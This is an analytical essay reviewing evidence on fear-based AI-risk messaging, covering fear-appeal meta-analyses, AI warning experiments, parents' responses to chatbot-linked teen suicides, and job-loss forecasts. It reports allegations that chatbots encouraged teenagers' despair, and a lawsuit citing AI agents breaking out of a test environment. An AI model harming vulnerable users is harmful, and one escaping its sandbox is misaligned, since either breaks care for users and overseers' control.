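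The results are mixed on mortality avoidance, which Trippenbach and colleagues blame for the weakness of extinction warnings. Messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16 on the same day, compared with 0.34 for messages that didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues don't count this as a real difference because the margins of error overlap slightly, but that is a strict test. Mentioning death may well weaken a message at first, though even messages that mentioned it persuaded people on average.

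The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals clearly backfired. But in PsyPost's *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all* (2015), one of them, Dolores Albarracín, called the effect small and advised against relying on fear alone.

### Why a stricter review disagrees

Two years earlier, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They accepted only experiments that measured behaviour and varied threat and efficacy independently. This requires at least four groups, so researchers can see how a stronger threat affects people who trust the remedy and people who don't.

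Only six studies qualified. A stronger threat changed behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations when efficacy was high, but had no significant effect when efficacy was low. Raising efficacy changed behaviour by 0.71 standard deviations when the threat was high, but had no significant effect when the threat was low. Peters and his co-authors therefore advise using threats only alongside something that has been shown to raise the audience's efficacy.

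The two reviews differ partly because they measured different things. Tannenbaum and colleagues included attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. They also compared messages that mentioned efficacy with messages that left it out, but readers may already believe a remedy works even if the message doesn't mention it. Someone who reads a frightening leaflet about tetanus, for example, probably already knows that a vaccine exists and trusts it. The 0.21 effect for messages without an efficacy statement may come largely from people like that.

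Fewer people have that kind of confidence in a remedy for dangerous AI. Most have never heard of a specific one, and some who have heard of one expect companies to ignore it. An AI warning that names no remedy is therefore probably closer to the low-efficacy condition that Peters, Ruiter and Kok describe than to a tetanus leaflet that omits the vaccine.

However, six studies can easily miss a small effect, so finding no significant effect at low efficacy doesn't show that the effect is zero, much less that the message backfires. The two reviews are compatible if frightening messages have a moderate effect on people who think the recommended action will work and a small effect, or possibly none, on people who don't.

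The 0.71 figure may be the most useful one for AI campaigners, because it suggests that convincing frightened people that they can do something has a large effect on what they do. Most Americans already tell pollsters that they are worried about AI, so a campaign might gain more by explaining its remedy than by making them more worried.

### Which kind of efficacy matters

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, asked whether it matters more to say that a remedy works or that it is easy. They combined 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, counting only intentions and behaviour, not attitudes. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.31.

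| What the frightening message says | Average effect |
|---|---|
| The remedy works | 0.35 |
| Nothing about whether the remedy works | 0.18 |
| The remedy may not work | 0.23 |
| The action is easy, or how to do it | 0.29 |
| Nothing about how easy the action is | 0.31 |
| The action is difficult | 0.09 |

Frightening messages had nearly twice the effect when they also said that the remedy works, but saying that it is easy made no difference. This suggests that "calls changed two votes last month" would be more useful in a campaign about AI than "it takes two minutes".

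Messages that cast doubt on the remedy still had a positive effect on average, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that frightened people turn against a message when they have no remedy. The effect for difficult actions was close to zero and may be zero.

The two meta-analyses share an author, Albarracín, and many of the same studies, so they don't confirm each other independently. Only one suitable experiment had varied self-efficacy by itself, so it is too early to conclude that the ease of the recommended action doesn't matter. About 80% of the messages were about health, where the recommended action is often fairly easy.

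Psychologists were still arguing in 2018 about whether fear appeals work. *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (Kok, Peters and colleagues, 2018) concluded that the evidence doesn't support positive effects of fear appeals. *Investigating Belief Falsehood* (White and Albarracín, 2018) replied that laboratory experiments do show changes in behaviour. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting* (Brewer, Hall and Noar, 2018) pointed to evidence from outside the laboratory. In a four-week trial led by Brewer, 40% of smokers with picture warnings on their cigarette packs tried to quit, compared with 34% of those with text-only warnings.

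By the end of this exchange, both sides accepted that frightening messages have small effects at best on people with low efficacy, unless something raises that efficacy. They still disagreed about whether such messages backfire. The cigarette trial tested fear-based warnings under favourable conditions, because smokers see the warning many times a day and know exactly what would remove the danger.

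### Fear and hope about the climate

Climate change is a closer comparison, since no one can stop it alone. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of only 0.06 for fear appeals about the environment, the smallest effect among their ten topics. Tannenbaum and colleagues had found 0.24 for messages about the environment or society, but they also counted attitudes. Frightening people about the environment may change what they think more than what they intend to do.

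A 2024 project led by the psychologist Madalina Vlasceanu tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. The gloomiest message increased sharing of climate information the most, while writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised support for climate policy the most. None got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several led them to do less.

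Hopeful messages don't reliably motivate people more than frightening ones. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding found in 2016 that good news about carbon emissions made people feel less at risk, and motivated them less than bad news did to reduce emissions. It also didn't make them feel more able to help. A hopeful message can reassure people that someone else is dealing with the danger, when the campaigner meant to show them that they could help.

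### Fear and hope about AI

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, tested something similar with AI in a dissertation experiment on 1,200 Americans, who either were in a control group or read one of three articles. All three articles explained that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear article discussed only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

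The fear article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a seven-point scale, 9% of those who read the fear article chose the highest level of risk, compared with 2% of the control group. They were a third as likely as the control group to choose the lowest level. Readers found the fear article less credible, which reduced its effect but didn't cancel it.

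Policy support depended on the policy. Johanna asked about a six-month pause on some AI development and about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines:

- The fear article raised support for a pause the most. People who felt more afraid were more supportive, and people who felt more hopeful were less so.
- All three articles raised support for the agency. The hope article had the highest average, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant.

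In this experiment, participants who felt more afraid also tended to support the agency more. The hope article caused less fear, but it seems to have made up for this by being more credible and by making regulation seem more effective. The experiment therefore does not prove that hope is better than fear at winning support for regulation.

These results make sense if people support drastic measures only when they think the danger is great enough. A pause is drastic, and an article about promising safety work gives readers a reason to think a pause is unnecessary. An agency is an ordinary measure that both frightened and hopeful readers can support. MIRI, which wants a worldwide shutdown, therefore has more reason to frighten people than a group that wants safety inspections.

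The experiment only partly fits Witte's model. Although the fear article offered no solution, its readers didn't respond with denial. They became more willing to look for information about AI risk and to talk about it. The hope article had a similar effect, but Johanna doesn't report one for the mixed article. This is odd because a threat followed by a reason for hope is close to the kind of message that should work under the model. These effects were small.

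Johanna acknowledges weaknesses in the study, including testing too many things without firm hypotheses. The study used only one article of each kind, so differences other than emotional tone could explain the results. The finding about efficacy is weaker than the finding about the articles, because Johanna assigned the articles at random but couldn't assign people's beliefs about regulation. Someone who already liked the idea of an agency would probably also say it would be effective.

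### A warning about less extreme risks

Frightening articles don't have to mention extinction to change people's views. In May 2024, researchers at Georgia State University gave Americans a short mock news article about either the benefits or the risks of AI, while a control group read only a definition. The article about risks covered harmful errors, unfeeling robots, surveillance and students who no longer learn to write. The table shows how far each article moved people's answers from the control group's on seven-point scales:

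| Question | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do the benefits of AI outweigh the risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| How important is federal regulation? | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI? | No significant change | +0.31 |

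The article about risks had a stronger effect than the one about benefits on every question. It also changed people's beliefs about AI much more than their support for regulation. That may be because most Americans already favour regulation, which leaves less room for support to grow.

The article about risks also made people less confident that science solves problems without creating new ones. That could cause trouble for a campaign that depends on scientists' warnings, although it isn't quite the same as distrusting scientists.

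The estimated effects may be somewhat too large. The researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to skip, so the people who remained in the article groups may have been more patient or more interested than the control group. But this difference is unlikely to explain effects in opposite directions.

The length of a message may matter too. In an earlier experiment by Bingaman and colleagues (2021), one sentence saying that AI could "spell the end of humanity" lowered support for developing AI only from 58% to 55%. The Georgia State article was about 400 words long. The two texts also described different dangers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of length, but a single sentence about extinction may give people too little to change their minds.

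### When a warning weakens faith in the remedy

A newer experiment suggests a problem for campaigners who want safety tests. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms matters. Between January and May 2026, they also gave a separate group of Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. One compared AI's future power to that of nuclear weapons. The results cover 97 people who passed a reading test.

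After reading, these people thought AI's effect on society was worse than they had before, and they were less confident that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence for each change with a Bayes factor. The data were about 37 times more likely if confidence in testing had changed than if it hadn't, and about 147,000 times more likely if views of AI's effect on society had changed than if they hadn't.

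Confidence in safety testing is a form of response efficacy. The packet seems to have made people more worried about AI but less confident in one of the most popular remedies. Under Witte's model, this combination is risky. A campaign that frightens people about uncontrollable AI and then asks them to support safety tests may have to rebuild the confidence in testing that it has just damaged.

The loss of confidence could also help other campaigners, because someone who stops believing in tests might start to support a pause or a ban. Hou and colleagues didn't ask about either, so we can't tell from their results whether these readers gave up on remedies or wanted stronger ones.

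The packet didn't clearly change people's views on loss of control, but the evidence was inconclusive and doesn't rule out an effect. People answered different questions on this topic before and after reading, which makes a change harder to detect.

The result on safety testing has the same weakness. If the later questions invited more pessimistic answers, some of the fall in confidence would not be due to the packet. The result on AI's effect on society is more secure because it rests on a single repeated question and the evidence is very strong.

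In the main experiment, with 718 people, human-like descriptions of AI made little difference to readers' opinions. What the article said about the dangers seems to have mattered much more. Writers may do better to focus on that than on whether to say that an AI system "thinks" or "decides", at least for a single article.

### How long the effects last and whether people act

None of these AI experiments followed up with participants later. Hou and colleagues measured opinions within one session, Johanna's participants answered right after reading, and the audience at the Harvard event gave its second answers straight away. A week of ordinary news might undo most of the change, or a conversation with a friend might strengthen it.

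Health research provides some evidence that the effects last. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no sign that fear appeals were less effective in studies that measured the outcome more than two weeks later. But only 27 samples were measured that late, and most of the others were measured on the same day. Participants also didn't usually hear an opposing campaign in the meantime, whereas voters would if AI companies advertised against a bill.

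Evidence about behaviour is even scarcer. Johanna asked whether people intended to look for information or start a conversation about AI risks in the next six months, but didn't check whether they did. The Georgia State researchers asked only for opinions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, shows why measuring behaviour matters. It found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions, but the only study that measured whether people got vaccinated found no difference between a flipchart with a fear appeal and one without.

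The Social Change Lab trial is the main exception for AI because it gave people a real petition to sign. However, its pooled figure doesn't show how many signed because of the extinction message, and signing an online petition is one of the easiest political actions.

Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle most of this for AI. It would compare a frightening warning with a milder one, each with and without a credible remedy, and count how many people phoned their representative over the following month. A campaign group with a large mailing list could do this fairly cheaply by randomly assigning each recipient one of four versions of an email, then asking those who clicked on the phone number whether they had called.

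## What parents respond to

Many parents were uneasy about AI companions before Adam Raine's death, the best-known case, reached the news. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey in June 2025, 52% of parents worried about their child forming a friendship with an AI and 69% about a romance. Coverage of Raine's death began two months later, so it can't have caused these worries, although Sewell Setzer's case had been in the news since the previous October. The messages about children that scored so well in Seismic's test in autumn 2025 probably drew on a fear people already had.

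### What parents worry about

Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that advises families on technology, found that 84% of parents worried about AI misusing children's data and 70% about its effect on creativity. More than half worried that AI would make it harder for their children to find jobs. *Moms Across the Political Spectrum Urge Caution on AI in Schools* (Klein, 2026) describes a survey of 2,290 American mothers. About two-thirds worried about unsafe or inappropriate content, and just over half thought their children would struggle to tell real people and information from fake ones.

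Lists of parents' worries about AI don't tell a campaigner much. *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU* (Della Volpe, Arthur and colleagues, 2026) surveyed parents in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain about six risks. Each risk, including the impersonation of public figures, concerned between 84% and 87% of them. With answers this similar, a pollster can't tell which worry would get parents to a school board meeting. None of the six was a catastrophic risk, so the survey also can't show how parents would rank loss of control.

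Asking parents what they would allow is more informative. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) is a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American parents of teenagers. About 8 in 10 were happy for their teenager to look up information with a chatbot, but fewer than a third accepted casual conversation and only 18% accepted emotional support or advice. *Mental health chatbots for kids?* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) reports that 76% of 572 parents were uncomfortable with AI-led therapy for their child. Parents who used chatbots in everyday life were no more comfortable with it than others, so this doesn't look like a simple fear of the unfamiliar.

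Parents are less reliable on what their children actually do. In the Pew survey, 51% said their teenager used chatbots, but 64% of the teenagers said they did. European parents also had the wrong idea of what teenagers use AI for:

| Use of AI | Parents who think teenagers do this | Teenagers who say they do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 39% | 56% |
| Making images or videos | 47% | 27% |
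| Personal advice | 33% | 18% |
| Companionship | 20% | 5% |

Teenagers may not tell pollsters that they use chatbots for company, but a fourfold gap suggests that many parents base their impression of teenagers' chatbot use on the news. Pew Research Center (2026) found that American teenagers report mostly practical uses, with 57% searching for information and 54% getting help with schoolwork.

The worry still has some basis. Adam Raine's father testified that the family had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool and that his son had first used it for homework. A parent who learns that their child uses a chatbot only for essays still doesn't know whether that will change.

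### Two families and a Senate hearing

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot company Character.AI, its founders and Google. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. Both families allege that a chatbot became their son's confidant, encouraged his despair and failed to direct him to people who could help.

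Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, told a Senate subcommittee about their sons in September 2025. The official record, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025), also includes testimony from a Texas mother, identified as Jane Doe, whose son was living in a treatment centre. She had set screen-time limits, used parental controls and kept him off social media.

These parents moved the argument from what AI might become to what companies were already selling. Garcia compared chatbots with tobacco, cars without seat belts and unsafe toys. Legislators know to ask whether a company tested a dangerous product, whether it warned customers and whether victims can sue. They have no similar set of questions for a machine that might take over the world. Many legislators also regret how slowly they dealt with social media, and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological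 Association reminded them of that delay at the hearing.

Companies and officials responded quickly by the standards of technology policy:

- Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in autumn 2025. In January 2026 it settled with Garcia and four other families on undisclosed terms, according to Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.
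- OpenAI promised parental controls and age restrictions after families sued, as Duffy (2025), in *Nearly a third of American teens interact with AI chatbots daily*, reports.
- Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on one day in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of their claims echo ones Meta had recently settled. Oregon followed in November with a $2 billion suit, which Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns*, describes.
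- A Senate committee unanimously backed a bill on chatbots and minors, a vote that Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide* credits to families' testimony.

Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026, but not because of the parents alone. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) mentions significant revenue troubles as well as the lawsuits.

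### Why a parent's account persuades

Senator Richard Durbin said of his colleagues' reaction to families' testimony that "what was an issue far away came close to home". Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this effect partly to the self-reference effect and partly to the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. Participants in Seismic's focus groups repeatedly brought up Setzer and Raine as the worst that could happen.

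Other reasons are less psychological. Someone who hears that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction has to trust an expert's judgement, and other experts will give a very different number. Garcia, by contrast, was describing her own son, and she could say which company made the product. The parents also asked for things that someone in the room or at the company could do. Jane Doe wanted independent certification of AI products before children could use them, and the right to sue in open court instead of going to private arbitration. Raine wanted OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw the model his son had used.

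All this is plausible, but nobody seems to have randomly assigned parents to hear either such testimony or an extinction estimate and compared the results. Seismic's message test is some evidence against it, since emotional stories did worse there than plain statements of risk. Perhaps a written message of a sentence or two can't reproduce what a bereaved parent conveys in person. If so, a leaflet telling the story would have little of the same effect.

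A parent's account can't show how common such harm is, and the availability heuristic will lead many listeners to overestimate it. It also can't establish what caused a death, since suicide rarely has a single cause. The five cases that Character.AI settled ended without a trial. Most American teenagers use chatbots, so some of those who die by suicide will have used one even if it played no part. The families have a stronger case because they rely on what the chatbots wrote, not just on the fact that their children used them, but a court would still have to weigh that evidence against everything else in a young person's life.

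Retelling these deaths can prompt vulnerable people to imitate them, so guidelines on reporting suicide recommend that journalists leave out methods and simple explanations. Campaigners who want to alarm parents should follow the same guidelines, since teenagers will see the material too.

For anyone concerned with extinction, the main weakness of warnings about children is that they leave out AI's other risks. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) quotes a bereaved father who said that AI would help to cure cancer and raise productivity, and asked why it needed to talk to children at all. A listener could agree with all of this and be satisfied by an age limit, while the companies went on building more powerful systems.

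Some child-safety campaigners go further and seek to stop the development of the most advanced AI. Heat Initiative is one of four plaintiffs suing to do this. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), opens with OpenAI's agents breaking out of their test environment rather than a story about a child. The plaintiffs evidently thought they needed a different kind of story to argue for halting frontier development.

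### What happens when adults try to frighten the young

Parents who take a warning seriously have to decide what to tell their children. Adults have often tried to scare young people into behaving safely, and researchers have evaluated some of these attempts.

The usual example of a fear-based warning that failed is D.A.R.E., a programme in which American police officers have taught schoolchildren about drugs since 1983. In 2004 Steven West and Keri O'Neal combined 11 evaluations and found an average effect of about 0.02 standard deviations, which is almost zero. A team led by Donald Lynam followed about 1,000 pupils for ten years and found no lasting difference between those who took D.A.R.E. and those who received ordinary drug education.

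However, D.A.R.E. is a poor test of fear-based warnings. Besides describing the harms of drugs, the officers taught pupils to resist peer pressure and tried to raise their self-esteem, so the programme's failure is as much evidence against those methods as against frightening children.

Scared Straight programmes, which are a better test, had worse results. They took young offenders, and others whom adults thought likely to offend, into prisons where inmates described life inside, often aggressively. In 2013, Anthony Petrosino and colleagues reviewed nine trials with nearly 1,000 participants. In the seven trials they could combine, the visits increased the odds of later offending by roughly 60% to 70%. If 30 out of 100 teenagers would have offended without a visit, a 70% increase in the odds means that about 42 would offend after one.

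Here a frightening intervention clearly backfired, which the large review of health messages did not find. The reason isn't obvious. Some teenagers may have taken the inmates' taunts as a dare or admired the inmates, and spending the day with other delinquents may also have contributed. None of this resembles a conversation at home, so the result gives parents no reason to expect that one frightening remark about chatbots will make a child use them more.

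Internet safety lessons are a closer comparison. A 2011 review led by Faye Mishna found only three studies good enough to include. The lessons taught children more about the dangers but didn't significantly change their risky behaviour. Lisa Jones, Kimberly Mitchell and Wendy Walsh later examined the materials of four American programmes and found that most lacked features of effective prevention programmes, such as enough time and chances to practise a skill.

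Practice is probably the most useful idea here for parents. A child can rehearse what to do when a chatbot says something disturbing, as in a fire drill. This doesn't work for extinction, because a ten-year-old has nothing to rehearse. These studies also provide very little evidence about how to persuade parents themselves. The research on fear and efficacy among adults is a better guide to that.

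### What families are told to do

Professional bodies and child-safety groups offer parents a mixture of firm rules and advice on how to talk:

- Common Sense Media advises against companion chatbots for anyone under 18. Common Sense Media (2026) also tells parents not to give AI toys to children aged 5 and under, and to be extremely cautious about them from 6 to 12.
- UNICEF's *Parenting in the AI age* suggests that parents go through privacy settings with their child and talk regularly about what is safe to share.
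- Joanna Parga-Belinkie, a paediatrician, warns in WSFL's *Children are asking AI chatbots for advice on sex and mental health* that children can become attached to a chatbot and believe it is human. The broadcaster's experts advise parents to monitor phones, ask questions and find out which apps a child downloads.
- A Yale psychologist in CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* recommends being curious about what teenagers do with AI, not just passing down warnings.

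No trial seems to have compared families who follow any of this advice with families who don't. Families lose almost nothing by following a rule such as keeping AI toys away from toddlers, even if it turns out to be unnecessary. The missing evidence matters more for advice on conversation, because a parent can easily have the recommended talk and achieve nothing.

Survey estimates vary on how many parents have talked to their children about AI. About 4 in 10 parents in the Pew survey had never discussed chatbots with their teenager. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 44% of children aged 9 to 17 said no parent had talked to them about using AI safely. But the Family Online Safety Institute's *More Than Half of Teen AI Chatbot Users Use Them Daily* (2026) reports that 90% of parents had done so in the past year, and 85% of teenagers agreed. The institute surveyed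 only families whose teenagers use chatbots, so its higher figures aren't evidence of a sudden increase in these conversations.

In the Common Sense Media survey, 17% of children who used chatbots had seen something they felt wasn't all right or wasn't meant for their age, and only a third of them told a trusted adult. This may be the strongest reason to prefer curiosity to alarm, because a child who expects a frightened parent to confiscate the phone has a good reason to say nothing. That explanation is an inference, since the researchers didn't ask whether the children who kept quiet had more anxious parents.

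Jane Doe's testimony shows the limits of all advice to families. Senator Josh Hawley pointed out that she had done everything the experts recommend. UNICEF says responsibility can't fall only on families and asks companies for safer default settings. Yet in the Family Online Safety Institute's survey, 88% of parents said they were responsible for their teenager's safety with chatbots, and only 43% said the companies were.

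Campaigners should take that gap seriously. People in Seismic's focus groups often saw retraining as their own responsibility, and parents who hear a warning about chatbots could likewise tighten the rules at home and consider the matter closed. But three in four parents told Common Sense Media that they favoured government oversight of AI, so most don't see oversight and rules at home as alternatives.

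### Raising catastrophic risk with relatives

No published trial seems to have tested messages about catastrophic risk specifically on parents. The available material consists of advice from organisations and personal accounts from people who have tried to explain the danger to their families.

The organisations disagree about how to begin. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends explaining where the concern comes from before mentioning existential risk. It suggests saying that AI may soon be much smarter than humans and that we may not be able to control it. It advises against technical terms that might put newcomers off, but doesn't object to the word "extinction". ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* supplies quotations about catastrophe from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and company heads, then suggests describing what AI can already do. Someone who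 has never heard of Hinton may not be impressed, but might be surprised that a company head would say such a thing about the company's own product.

*How to talk to people about AI threat*, by someone who claims to be good at these conversations, focuses more on the listener. It advises noticing how they react and asking them rather than guessing. That sounds right, because a relative worried about a pension needs a different conversation from one who thinks computers can't really think, while a survey experiment gives everyone the same text.

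Personal accounts show how awkward it can be to explain AI risk to family. In *How to explain AI risk EA concepts to family and friends*, someone wants to convince their mother that their work is worthwhile without sounding as if they had joined a doomsday cult. One commenter guesses that stating the extinction risk directly will excite about 20% of people and "freak out the other 80%". The fear of alarming relatives is common. Someone who keeps bringing up an invisible danger that threatens everyone can seem like a missionary to a relative who doesn't share the belief.

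A letter may help with that, since the family can read it in their own time. Someone who works on AI risk at the funder Coefficient Giving wrote *A personal letter on transformative AI* after spending Passover with their family. They felt unable to keep having normal conversations without mentioning how quickly life might change, so they wrote down what they expected. This at least makes clear that the writer is worried and isn't reciting a campaign message. But people whose relatives stopped answering are less likely to publish a guide, so this kind of material will over-represent methods that worked.

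In a parenting article from The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical organisation, the policy adviser Brad Littlejohn tells parents to worry only about what they can do something about. He picks education, emotions and employment, and leaves out the possibility that AI destroys the world. This is sensible advice for a parent lying awake at night, but it is flawed as a rule for citizens. One parent can do almost nothing about dangerous AI, but many parents together might get a law passed, and they will never start if each of them waits until the problem looks manageable.

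### What children expect

Most children aren't gloomy about AI. In the Common Sense Media survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, 14% expected AI to have mostly negative effects on their lives in the next few years, and 17% expected this in adulthood. About half expected good and bad effects in equal measure. Courthouse News Service's *Survey* reports from Pew's data that nearly 4 in 10 American teenagers expect AI to affect their lives positively over the next two decades.

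Teenagers' worries about AI seem to vary with their circumstances. Della Volpe and colleagues found that 30% of European teenagers worried about their economic future because of AI. The figure was 48% in Spain. It was 41% in households under financial strain, compared with 23% in more comfortable ones. A warning about jobs will therefore frighten some children much more than others, and those children's parents may be the least able to reassure them.

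None of these findings measures fear of extinction, but climate researchers have asked young people a similar question. In a 2021 survey led by Caroline Hickman, 56% of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries agreed that humanity is doomed. Respondents who thought their government was responding badly tended to be more distressed. If children react to AI in a similar way, it would help for a parent who mentions the danger to also say who is working on it, though nobody has tested this.

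Even parents who believe AI is dangerous find it hard to live according to that belief. In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise considers it possible that AI will kill or incapacitate many people. Yet she mostly imagines her children growing up in an ordinary world where they go to college and have jobs, "but with better phones".

### From worry to a school ban

In September 2026 the two largest US school districts restricted students' use of generative AI. Education Week reported that New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Parents had been asking for tighter rules for months. In a February poll of 1,511 parents for the National Parents Union, 8 in 10 wanted more guardrails on AI for children, and nearly half said their child's school had told them nothing about its AI policy (Vilcarino, 2026, *How Do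 Parents Want Schools to Handle AI?*).

But the bans go further than most parents nationwide wanted. In the same poll, 52% thought AI tools in schools had equal benefits and downsides. About a third of the mothers in Klein's article were open to schools using AI with proper oversight, and only a fifth wanted schools to limit children's exposure. In the National Parents Union's *Protected, Not Restricted* (2026), parents wanted both safety rules and lessons that would prepare their children for work. These polls don't show what parents in New York or Los Angeles thought, and the National Parents Union advocates for its own positions, but they give little sign that parents in general wanted bans.

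Parents' views on AI in schoolwork also depend heavily on how the question is worded. About 6 in 10 told Pew they would be fine with their teenager using a chatbot to help with schoolwork, but most told Common Sense Media that using AI in school assignments was unacceptable and should have consequences. The word "help" suggests tutoring, while "assignments" suggests cheating. A school district could therefore cite a survey to support either banning AI or buying it.

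A ban appeals to school boards because it is easy to explain, parents can see that something has happened, and nobody needs to agree about superintelligence. But it doesn't address what parents object to most, which is a chatbot becoming a child's friend or counsellor. A child is more likely to find one on a phone in the bedroom than in a classroom. If schools respond to the bans by also dropping their lessons on AI, some children will lose the only adult who talked to them about it.

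## What employers and workers respond to

In the workplace, a warning about AI may be a forecast that jobs will disappear, a memo telling staff to be careful with chatbots, or an engineer telling a company that its own systems are dangerous. Evidence about one doesn't easily apply to the others, because each audience has different options for responding.

### Public warnings of job loss

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known forecast. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He accused AI companies and the government of "sugar-coating" this and hoped to jolt them into preparing.

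Most of the remedies Amodei discussed were for governments, including retraining programmes, better briefings for Congress and a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of what AI companies earn when people use their models. Workers got much less advice. They could learn to use AI and think early about their choice of career, but a newly hired paralegal who believes the forecast has little reason to think this would be enough.

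Amodei's tone then changed several times. In January 2026 he warned of a lasting underclass of unemployed or very badly paid workers, according to Fortune (2026). In May he brought up the Jevons paradox, in which people may use more of something once it becomes cheaper to produce. If AI makes lawyers ten times as productive, legal services get cheaper, more people buy them, and the number of lawyers might grow. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, points out that this takes time, and Amodei said AI was moving faster than earlier technologies. In June, Amodei wrote that lasting job loss was still possible.

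Other executives were less worried. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the idea that AI would wipe out half of all jobs "ridiculous", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had expected heavy job losses among entry-level office workers, admits in Thubron's *Sam Altman is "delighted" his AI jobs apocalypse prediction was wrong* that his intuitions were off, but defends having raised the risk.

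Employers seem to have become less alarmed too. Hindustan Times' *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario* cites a survey by the consultancy EY-Parthenon in which the share of chief executives expecting AI investment to significantly reduce headcount fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026. Thubron mentions another survey in which 99% of almost 1,000 executives expected AI to trigger layoffs at their companies within two years. Both results could be accurate, since an executive who expects to lay off a dozen people out of ten thousand expects layoffs but not a significant reduction in headcount.

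David Autor, an economist at MIT, offered two explanations for the executives' change of tone. They may have noticed that the labour market wasn't collapsing, or they may have realised that it's bad business to say your product will destroy the economy. Workers can't easily tell which explanation is right, and if they suspect the second, they have reason to distrust both the reassurance and the original warning.

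The evidence on young workers supports a narrower warning than Amodei's. In August 2026, Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that total headcount showed no discernible fall. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Hindustan Times describes a study in which the companies that invested most in AI grew employment about 10% more than similar companies that hadn't adopted it. However, companies that are already growing may have more money to spend on AI.

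Amodei's five-year forecast runs until 2030, so it is too early to say he was wrong. But most listeners will remember "half of all entry-level jobs" and forget the time limit. A campaigner who says that some young people are finding it harder to get a first office job can point to data now, and won't have to retract the claim if unemployment stays low next year.

### Why worried workers rarely turn to politics

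American workers were uneasy before Amodei's Axios interview. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a Pew survey of more than 5,200 workers, published three months earlier, in which 32% expected AI to reduce their job opportunities in the long run. Thirty-six percent felt hopeful about AI at work and 33% felt overwhelmed. Gallup found a rise in job worries in 2026, after a year of such forecasts, layoffs and workers trying the tools themselves, so nobody can say how much the forecasts contributed.

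Messages about jobs ranked first in the Seismic Foundation's test, but they may not help a campaign much, because people in the foundation's focus groups tended to see retraining rather than politics as the answer. That is reasonable for an individual. A bookkeeper who learns a new skill may keep her job whatever Congress does, while her vote will almost certainly not decide an election.

A warning that ends with career advice may therefore make the problem worse, because it reinforces the idea that workers must protect themselves individually. Campaigners would do better to name something that workers can only win collectively. In 2023, for example, after a strike of nearly five months, the Hollywood screenwriters' union won contract terms that prevent studios from crediting AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. But the screenwriters already had a strong union and a contract up for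 renewal, and most office workers have neither, so the example is better evidence for the value of organisation than for the wording of the warning.

People may also be worried about more than money. Seismic's participants often talked about respect and being replaceable, when American unemployment was only about 4%. A token tax that pays people for losing their work wouldn't do much to address those concerns.

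### What security training says about frightening staff

For decades, companies have used fear to warn employees about computer threats, usually stolen passwords and ransomware. Researchers have tested some of these messages, which are the closest well-studied parallel to an employer's warning about AI.

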